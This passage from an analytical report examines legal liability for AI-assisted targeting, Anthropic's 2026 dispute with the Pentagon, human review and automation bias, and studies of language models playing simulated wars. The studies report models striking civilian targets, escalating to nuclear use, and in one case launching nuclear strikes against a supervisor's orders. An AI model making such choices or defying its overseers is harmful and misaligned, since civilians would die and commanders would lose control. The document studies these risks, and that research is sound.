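A family that cannot sue the state may sue the company. American product liability law recognises three kinds of defect, and the munition could have any of them. It has a manufacturing defect if this unit left the factory with a scratched lens. It has a design defect if the company could have added pictures of buses to the training images, or raised the threshold for an attack, at a reasonable cost. The third kind, failure to warn, would apply if the company knew that its software confused buses with troop carriers and did not tell the buyer.

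American courts have not settled whether software by itself is a product. A new European Union directive defines it as one, and will apply to products that firms put on the market after 9 December 2026. A munition with software inside is easier to classify as a product, but its maker has other defences.

The best known is the government contractor defence, which the Supreme Court laid down in *Boyle v. United Technologies* in 1988. A Marine helicopter crashed during training and the pilot drowned. His father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards, but the military's contract required a hatch that did so. The court decided that federal law can override a claim like this, which would make the firm pay for what the government ordered. A contractor has to show three things:

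1. The United States approved precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about the dangers of the specifications.

The court contrasted the helicopter with an air conditioner for which the government specifies only the cooling capacity. The manufacturer of the air conditioner is free to include a safety feature and can be liable for leaving it out.

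If the ministry in the bus case were the Pentagon, the result would depend on who chose the feature that caused the mistake.

| Facts | Boyle defence |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon set the threshold after the firm warned that the munition would hit buses | Likely to succeed |
| The Pentagon set the threshold, but the firm hid trials that showed the confusion | Fails, because the firm gave no warning |
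| The Pentagon asked for software that recognises armour and left the details to the firm | Likely to fail, as with the air conditioner |
| The firm delivered a different version of the software from the one the Pentagon approved | Fails if the difference caused the strike |

These rules give suppliers a good reason to report weaknesses in writing. A written warning might protect the supplier but leave victims' families with nobody to sue, since the government that accepted the risk is immune.

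Weapons makers have a second defence, which courts built on the combatant-activities exception. The exception protects only the government. But in 1992 a federal appeals court in California dismissed a lawsuit by relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner, including claims against the companies that built Aegis. The court reasoned that in wartime nobody owes a duty of care to people the military directs force against. That reasoning would also cover the bus passengers, since the military aimed at them, though by mistake.

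In April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed military contractors' protection from lawsuits. Winston Hencely, an American soldier, suffered brain injuries at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan in 2016 when he confronted a suicide bomber who worked for a subcontractor of the military contractor Fluor. Army investigators found that Fluor had not given the man the supervision its contract required. A lower court threw out Hencely's lawsuit because it concerned combatant activities under military command, but the Supreme Court revived it by six votes to three. The majority held that such claims can proceed where the military neither ordered nor authorised the conduct. Even if the government's interest in combat can sometimes block a lawsuit, it can do so only when the contractor's action could fairly count as the military's own.

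The three dissenters feared that a jury would judge military policy, and that lawyers would demand secret documents and cross-examine commanders. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicted that contractors would reconsider their risks and prices.

The Hencely ruling should help the families if the munition had a flaw that the Pentagon never asked for or knew about. The company would answer that the strike was plainly a military decision. The military's role in Hencely's case was much weaker, since nobody in the army chose to let the bomber walk around the base. Courts will have to decide whether the relevant conduct is the company's design or the army's attack. Focusing on the design seems more faithful to the ruling, because the majority asked what the government had told the contractor to do.

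### A general-purpose model sold through an integrator

The company that made the munition also knew what it was for. When a targeting system uses a language model, the developer has trained the model for many uses, and an integrator, here Palantir, connects it to other software and to the military's files. The fullest public account of who does what is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The table combines that account with details from other sources.

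| Task | Who does it for Claude in military systems |
|---|---|
| Train the model | Anthropic |
| Set the terms of use | Anthropic, in contracts that the Pentagon's suppliers accept |
| Connect the model to Maven | Palantir |
| Test the model before use | Cloud companies and the Pentagon |
| Supply target data | Intelligence agencies |
| Choose and configure the datasets | Military planners |
| See the questions and answers | Military users, but not Anthropic |

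Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that the Defense Intelligence Agency gives Central Command information about targets. The Asser Institute says that planners select the datasets behind a recommendation and that the software can flag old data. A wrong answer could therefore come from the model, the way Palantir connected it, or an outdated file.

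Anthropic cannot open, change or switch off a model once it runs on the Pentagon's systems. The military version includes a monitor that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block requests. The company has no technical means of enforcing its terms of use, which are only a promise in a contract.

This is why Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, could not tell Bloomberg in June how the military had used Claude when asked about an American strike on a school in Iran. According to The Next Web, he still said that the company's principle was for a human to make the final decision, and that he thought the military had followed it. The Next Web reasonably objects that he couldn't know this without knowing how the model was used. He may have been relying on what the Pentagon told him or on the way Maven works, but Anthropic was still vouching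 for a use it could not check.

For the families in the second version of the bus case, this arrangement seems to weaken one obstacle, the Boyle defence, but adds several others. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated that the defence generally does not cover a stock model, meaning a product the supplier already sells. Claude's military version is not quite a stock model, but unless the Pentagon specified how summaries should handle contradictory evidence, the developer could not say it was following the Pentagon's instructions when the model left out the bus notice.

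The developer would have other defenses. Under American law, the maker of a sound component is usually not liable for a dangerous product someone else builds with it, unless the maker substantially participated in the product's design. The developer could also argue that it had warned about errors, that the Pentagon had tested the model, and that a commander with access to the file made the decision. The integrator may be easier to sue. If Palantir had added an instruction to keep every summary to four sentences, that would be its own design choice in a product it had sold for targeting.

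A developer that cannot see how the military uses its model is helped in court, because it cannot know about a particular misuse. But this also prevents the developer from making the model safer. A car maker learns about bad brakes from accident reports and can recall the cars. If the military's reports are secret, a developer may never find out that its model writes "confirmed" when the evidence conflicts. Requiring the military to report serious errors to suppliers would help developers correct them, and a developer that received the reports could no longer plead ignorance.

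### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The terms of use became the subject of a public dispute in 2026. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones. They permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, these limits caused no problems for two years, during which the company received a top secret clearance.

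In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted to replace all the restrictions on Claude's use with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

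Anthropic's main argument about weapons, which Amodei made to the Pentagon, was that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. He also argued that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law had not anticipated. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

The Pentagon argued that the law should limit the armed forces and that a private company should have no veto over them. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that at a meeting in December Anthropic had expected the military to call it in real time for permission to make an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of the company's technology in an operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

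Both arguments have some force. A supplier's engineers know best where their model fails, and an army that overrules them takes on the risk. But voters can remove a government and not a chief executive, and an officer under fire shouldn't have to consult a company. A lawful use can still be unreliable, which is a problem for the Pentagon's position. American policy does not require a human in the loop, so a use of Claude that Anthropic thought unsafe could still be lawful.

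On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label the government can use to shut a supplier out of its systems, or he might use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the military six months to phase them out, and Hegseth barred military contractors from dealing with the company. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. On 4 March, a day after signing one of the designations, the Pentagon was still negotiating, and Michael wrote that the two sides were "very close".

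Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had violated its right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them in public. The government at first claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation, but later relied instead on the risk that the company might tamper with a future version. The government also conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

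The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary, whereas the law in the Washington case also covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic did this by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

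According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter a model already in use, but the court found it enough for the designation that the company trained the model and could supply updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in her dissent that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her reading seems better suited to the problem, since every developer shapes what its model will do, and the majority's test could apply to almost any safety training that a customer dislikes.

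Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

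For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also said that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two in the court record, and hard to reconcile with the military's use of Claude in Maven.

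Less is known publicly about other suppliers' terms. Hegseth told Anthropic that its competitors had never raised such concerns, and his January order suggests that companies with newer contracts have accepted some form of "any lawful use". OpenAI announced an agreement on the day of the deadline. It reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, though he was describing a rival's deal during a bitter dispute.

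The two big rulings of 2026 give suppliers different incentives. After Hencely's case, a company has more reason to tell the military what its product cannot safely do, because it may have to pay for a flaw the military did not order. After the D.C. Circuit's decision, a company that turns such a warning into a restriction could lose the Pentagon's business. A supplier is probably safest writing a frank warning and then permitting every lawful use. That would at least leave a record of what officials knew when they accepted the risk, which an investigator or a prosecutor could use. But neither of Anthropic's disputed restrictions would have saved the passengers in the second version of the bus case, because the company did not object to its model summarising the file as long as a person approved the strike.

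## Human review of targets that a machine recommends

Armies and companies that use AI to find targets usually say publicly that a person makes the final decision. That decision matters only if the person can tell a good recommendation from a bad one and is free to reject it. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, warns that the user of a decision-support system can become "a passive approver" of the software's recommendations. The usual explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that merely requiring a human in the loop therefore creates a false sense of security.

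### What a reviewer needs

First, a reviewer needs time. In the second version of the bus case, the commander would have needed time to find the bus notice in the file. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), an army that deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets has no excuse for failing to take the precautions the law requires.

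The reviewer also needs competence, including knowledge of the area and the kinds of mistake the software makes, and the authority to refuse a recommendation. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) call for safeguards that let people question or override a recommendation, particularly when time is short. A formal right to refuse may not be enough if approving takes one click and refusing takes a page of explanation.

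*When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian research institute CIGI, gives a similar list: training, time, authority and institutional support. It leaves out independent information, meaning evidence that does not come from the software that recommended the target. An hour to review a target is little use to a commander who has only the model's summary to read. The summary and the map label may look like two sources, but they count as one if both rely on the same doubtful classifier result.

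Kahn objects that human intervention can make things worse. Navy pilots keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches their F/A-18, because the flight computer handles the launch more safely than they would. But a catapult launch is nearly the same every time, and the Navy knows how well the computer performs, while few targeting systems have a comparable record.

### Tracking and tracing

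The phrase "meaningful human control" became popular after the British campaign group Article 36 used it in 2013, and later entered the treaty talks. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more exactly in a 2018 article, with two conditions that apply to the whole system of people, software and procedures.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. One test is whether the outcome would change if an important fact changed. In the second version of the bus case, the army's reasons included sparing civilians, and its file contained evidence of a bus. The strike went ahead just as it would have without that evidence, so the system failed to track the fact that mattered most, even though a person approved the strike.

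The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects. The commander knew the decision was theirs, but may not have known how often the model omits information. The model's developer knew more about these omissions, but may not have known that anyone was using the model to choose targets. There may have been no one who met both parts of the condition.

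On this account, human approval is neither sufficient for control nor always necessary. A ship's gun that fires automatically at missiles over an empty sea could satisfy both conditions if its crew understood it and accepted responsibility for it. The account's weakness is that it sets no limit on how often a system may miss a relevant fact, as every system sometimes does.

### Experiments with the public

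Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested automation bias on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft with some features hidden and had 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then gave an opinion, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had finished its testing and training.

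Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, and their results supported this. The estimated chance that a person would change an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most.

These figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure influence rather than bias. The participants also did little better than chance, correctly identifying an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is guessing is unlikely to do worse by following a well-tested adviser.

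In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) simulated drone strikes and reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. After they answered, a robot agreed or disagreed at random, and they gave a final answer and chose whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times without learning which answers were right.

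The first experiment had 135 participants. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent. The second had 423 participants, who took part online. Although the robot had told them that it could be wrong, they reversed in 67.3 per cent of the cases where it disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

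Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real targeting, and their participants were not soldiers. But the experiment is good evidence of how people behave when they have nothing to check advice against. Once the symbol had disappeared, participants had only their memory to rely on, and those who gave in to the robot had been much less sure of their first answer than those who resisted.

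### Experiments with soldiers

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, which anyone could answer by comparing the picture with a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. Those trials seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues analysed only the rounds with wrong advice, the predicted rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group.

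The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference. Kahn and colleagues tentatively attribute the cadets' greater attention to military training. The cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77 per cent right during practice against 52 per cent for the public, but they still differed from the public after the analysis allowed for this.

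Both groups reportedly rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to dismiss a machine's advice even when it is reliable. Judging by the number of trials, however, the figure seems to include cases in which people already had the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed. If so, it greatly overstates how much they distrusted the AI.

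People in this study followed wrong advice much less often than Holbrook's participants reversed their decisions, though the two rates are not strictly comparable because Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements. Even the civilians resisted wrong advice fairly well when they could compare the picture with a guide, so access to independent information probably explains more of the difference than military training does.

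*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a much larger military study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, also found too little trust rather than too much. Researchers built a close replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reports that the two experiments produced strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. This counts against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a machine suggests. It is weaker evidence about analysts who are months into a war and under pressure from superiors to produce more targets quickly.

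No published experiment seems to have measured how often officers follow wrong targeting advice from a language model. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical military decisions, participants took advice from a robot or a person, and several doubted that a computer could understand morality. Military Strategy Magazine describes trials at the U.S. Army War College in which language models were weak at calculation, geography and long-term memory. The trials did not examine whether a busy officer would notice these weaknesses.

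The closest evidence on reliance on AI comes from medicine. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses. Doctors have years of training in diagnosis and usually have more than 20 seconds to make one, so there is no obvious reason to expect intelligence analysts to do better.

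### The Vincennes and the Patriots

Three older accidents illustrate the opposite dangers of trusting a machine too little and trusting it too much. Kahn and colleagues write that when the warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. P. W. Singer writes in *Wired for War* (2009) that the crew instead trusted the computer's label too much. The Navy's inquiry gives some support to the first version, because the ship's recordings showed the aircraft climbing while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

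During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in separate accidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid, in units that relied on the automatic settings by default. A rule to distrust the machine might have prevented these deaths, but the opposite rule might have saved the airliner.

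### Lavender

The most serious allegations about hurried review concern Lavender, a program that the Israeli military used in Gaza. Fortune (2024) reported in April that the publications +972 and Local Call had described it at length. Nover, in *Israel's lethal AI*, attributes the account to anonymous intelligence officials, who said the program looked for suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and had identified 37,000 people as potential targets.

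According to Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024), which quotes the investigation, officers could adopt the Lavender program's lists without thoroughly checking why it had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One source said that staff would normally spend about "20 seconds" on a target before authorising a bombing, only to confirm that the person was male. They allegedly did this knowing that about 10 per cent of the program's choices were errors, such as people with only a loose connection to a militant group. Confirming that a target is male does not show whether he is a fighter, so even a perfect check would have missed most of those errors.

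The army did not deny that Lavender exists, but it disputes this account of human review. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported the army's position that the data is only advisory and that people make the key decisions. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* quotes its statement that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the legal definitions. The army was describing what its rules require, while the sources were describing what they say people did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible because they mainly disagree about what happened after the machine's initial screening.

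Kahn and colleagues think operators probably had more than seconds. They cite a later Washington Post investigation and attribute the results to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, some of the blame shifts from the reviewers to the commanders, because accepting a lower level of confidence means accepting more wrong targets.

The Conversation also mentions an intelligence officer who said that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". This is doubtful. One analyst spending 20 seconds on each name could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 6,200 hours, or 39 eight-hour days for a team of 20. Ten minutes is still very little for a decision to kill someone, but the calculation suggests that the length of a review depends mostly on how many analysts an army assigns and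 how long it will wait.

These accounts describe Lavender as a program that marked people as suspected militants, and none reports that it was generative AI. The dispute is therefore about how carefully people reviewed its lists, not about invented facts or misleading prose.

### What hurried reviewers let through

In this invented example, software recommends 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80 per cent of the errors approve 20 wrong targets, while hurried reviewers who catch 30 per cent approve 70. The table also includes a program that makes half as many errors.

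| Wrong targets among 1,000 | Share that reviewers catch | Wrong targets they approve |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 100 | 30% | 70 |
| 50 | 80% | 10 |
| 50 | 30% | 35 |

Hurried reviewers using the better program approve more wrong recommendations than careful reviewers using the worse one. The gap widens if the army uses the time it saves to attack more targets. With 3,000 recommendations from the original program, the hurried reviewers would approve 210 wrong ones.

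Better software may also make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If reviewers caught 60 per cent of the better program's errors, down from 80 per cent with the old one, they would approve 20 wrong targets, as many as before.

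*Augmentation or erosion?* gives an example of experts' misplaced trust. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. Competence therefore helped, but it did not replace the other conditions.

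An army could measure how many errors its reviewers catch by adding targets it knows are wrong to their queue, as airports test security staff with X-ray images of weapons that are not in the bags. Without such a check, officials who promise human review do not know whether their reviewers catch closer to 80 per cent of errors or 30 per cent.

### The moral crumple zone

When a strike goes wrong, the person who approved it is the easiest to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the moral and legal blame, even if they had little control over the system. This protects the technology's reputation.

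Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the early blame fell on operators who had been reading a misleading indicator light. Another is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Its autopilot disconnected when the speed sensors iced up, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised for. Elish argues that public accounts of such accidents concentrate on the operators' last mistake and neglect the design that made it likely.

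A procedure that gives an analyst 20 seconds to review a target and records the analyst's approval will produce a scapegoat even if nobody intends it to. The record will name the analyst, but it probably won't show who set the time limit.

Some lawyers would limit the reviewer's accountability. Corn (2024), a former U.S. Army lawyer, argues in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* that the law of war judges decisions rather than outcomes. Because no weapon is perfectly reliable, he thinks it would be wrong to hold a soldier or commander accountable for an error whose risk officials accepted when they bought and reviewed the system. But he allows that failing to monitor abnormal performance can make later violations foreseeable.

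Corn's argument would keep reviewers from taking the blame for failures they could do little to prevent, but it relies heavily on officials' certification of the system. Suppose officials approved a system after trials in which analysts spent 10 minutes on each target, and a unit then gave its analysts 20 seconds. The error rate the officials accepted would no longer apply. Kahn and colleagues argue that if standard procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, senior levels of the organisation are at fault.

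It seems fair to blame reviewers to the extent that they could decide for themselves. An analyst who had an hour, the raw file, proper training and a real right to refuse could do so, and should answer for the decision. If a superior took away any of these, much of the responsibility moves to the superior. The analyst may still share it, because someone who knows that a review is worthless can sometimes refuse to sign.

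### Fluent explanations

A language model can give a reviewer reasons as well as a recommendation, which should help because reasons are easier to challenge than a bare score. According to Schneier on Security, adding explanations to the replica in *Black Box Warfare* reduced algorithm aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. But lower aversion is an improvement only if reviewers accept more of the correct recommendations without accepting more of the wrong ones.

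The opposite worry is that confident prose makes a weak case look strong. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* makes this argument about coherent but badly reasoned answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible but found no direct test of it in the medical studies it reviewed. Holbrook's second experiment offers limited evidence. Participants reversed themselves in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a machine that only displayed its answer as text, and in 67.9 to 68.9 per cent with machines that talked. Conversation added little to an already strong influence. But the talking machines gave opinions without detailed reasons, and a page of apparent evidence might well persuade people more.

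An explanation probably helps more if a reviewer can check it. A link to the original intercept lets the reviewer examine the evidence. In the bus case, the phrase "confirmed by imagery and intercepts" was only another claim by the same model, and better writing could not have revealed that the bus notice was missing. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* describes the resulting paradox that people must already know the right answer to reliably avoid being misled. A commander who knew the bus timetable would have doubted the summary but would have had little need for it.

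One remedy is to have reviewers form an opinion before they see the machine's. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* found that this helped trainee teachers resist misleading advice. Holbrook and colleagues suggest something similar for life-or-death choices, or giving people advice only when they ask for it. In both the aircraft and the drone experiments, participants committed to an answer before the machine gave its own. A reviewer who starts from a list of recommended targets has no first answer to defend, and so may make more errors than those participants did. In the bus case, the commander could have studied the picture and the raw reports before reading the summary, but that would have used up the time the model was supposed to save.

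## How language models choose targets in simulated conflicts

The number of bad recommendations that reach a reviewer depends partly on which model produces them. Most public evidence on how models differ comes from simulated wars in which researchers let language models give the orders.

### Early work on escalation

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put models in charge of eight invented countries and recorded whether they made a crisis worse. They tested five off-the-shelf models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first. The models chose peaceful actions more often than aggressive ones, but most occasionally chose violent or even nuclear action. The same paper reports similar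 results from Xu and colleagues, who tested 12 later models in 2025 and saw models launch nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

Companies have long since replaced the models that Rivera and colleagues tested, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The method remains more useful because the team published its code.

### Ninety simulated wars

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted that code to study which targets a model attacks. Each simulation starts when an invented country, Oceana, launches a surprise air and missile offensive against its neighbour Eastland. The other four countries are a distant power with ties to Eastland, two regional powers and a mediator. One language model plays all six. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chooses up to three actions from a menu of 30, not counting messages. A model acting as narrator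 then summarises the consequences.

Half the actions the models could choose were strikes, with five on military targets such as airbases, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. The prompt told the models to treat their decisions as if they had real consequences for human lives. Drinkall ran GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 thirty times each, with ten runs set in each of the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, changing only the name of the region.

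Two of his four measures are the average numbers of civilian and dual-use strikes per run. The law has no dual-use category, so a strike on a bridge may be lawful if the bridge is a military objective at that moment. Deliberately striking a refugee camp breaks the rule of distinction. Since that rule binds only people, a "breach" in this study means a model chose a strike that would be unlawful if a person ordered it.

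The other two measures estimate harm. Drinkall gave each type of dual-use or civilian target a fixed casualty value, the average number of civilian deaths in three of the deadliest comparable attacks recorded between 2015 and 2024. The three attacks on hospitals killed 471, 100 and 60 people, so a hospital's value is 210. A bridge's is 5 and a railway station's is 30. One measure averages these values over all of a model's dual-use and civilian strikes, and the other averages the highest value from each run. A run with one strike on a bridge, one on a station and one on a hospital would have a mean of about 82 and a maximum of 210.

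| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one civilian strike | 66.7% | About a third | 16.7% |
| Civilian strikes per run | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per run | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Mean casualty value, days 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Mean casualty value, days 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

Llama was significantly more likely than the other two models to attack a civilian target at least once. For the number of civilian strikes, only the difference between Llama and Gemini was statistically significant, and the three models did not differ significantly in dual-use strikes. Llama's mean casualty value over whole runs was 28.4 and Gemini's was 17.6, but this difference was not significant after Drinkall corrected for multiple comparisons. The region had no significant effect on civilian strikes. Gemini chose 1.8 times as many dual-use strikes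 in the Middle East as in the South China Sea, but Drinkall thinks more runs are needed to draw a firm conclusion about regional bias.

Across all three models, the mean casualty value rose from 16.5 in the first four days to 27.7 in the last five. The share of days with at least one civilian strike rose from 2.5 to 25.3 per cent. Both increases largely reflect the same change, since a shift from bridges to hospitals raises the mean casualty value. Drinkall did not test the cause, but the models may have been continuing a pattern, because each day's prompt included a longer history of attacks.

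The models mostly avoided civilian targets. Six countries taking three actions a day for 14 days make 252 choices, and a player choosing at random from the menu would hit civilian targets about 40 times. Even Llama did so fewer than four times. But the models should never have hit these targets, and the harm was clear from the menu, which described the strike on a refugee camp as "causing extensive civilian harm".

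The casualty values are rough. One attack accounts for most of the hospital figure, and Drinkall deliberately chose deadly examples. Among the civilian targets, his main text lists a commercial airport where his appendix lists a school, and a refugee camp has a value of 86 in one and 64 in the other. The values are good enough to compare how harmful different models' choices were, but not to predict deaths.

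### Newer models and nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The available actions included eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but no model chose any of them.

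GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. An army that tested it only in open-ended games would have judged it restrained. Payne admits that he cannot fully isolate the effect of the deadlines, because only certain scenarios had them.

Of the three all-out nuclear attacks, Gemini chose one deliberately. In the other two, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum. One of those actions was a set of tactical nuclear strikes that GPT-5.2 described as limited to military targets and away from population centres. Payne's games also encouraged aggression, because they had winners and losers and some leaders were told in their prompts that the opportunity might not come again.

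*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary targeting. Its 136 scenarios are based on real conflicts since 1945, with names removed and legal dilemmas added, such as human shields or a military objective next to a protected building. Experts in military law annotated each scenario, so the benchmark has a standard of correctness that Drinkall's lacks. Of the nine models tested, the best commercial ones mostly recommended lawful actions, while small models meant for portable hardware broke the rules in up to nearly 70 per cent of cases. Models did much worse when they were compressed to save memory or when information was withheld. A munition without a radio link would have to carry a small, compressed model and would often have incomplete information.

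Asking the models to reason step by step reduced violations in this benchmark. Xu and colleagues reportedly found that better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices in their simulations. The two tests are too different to settle whether reasoning makes models safer, but an army should not assume a model is safe because it reasons at length.

### Comparisons with human experts

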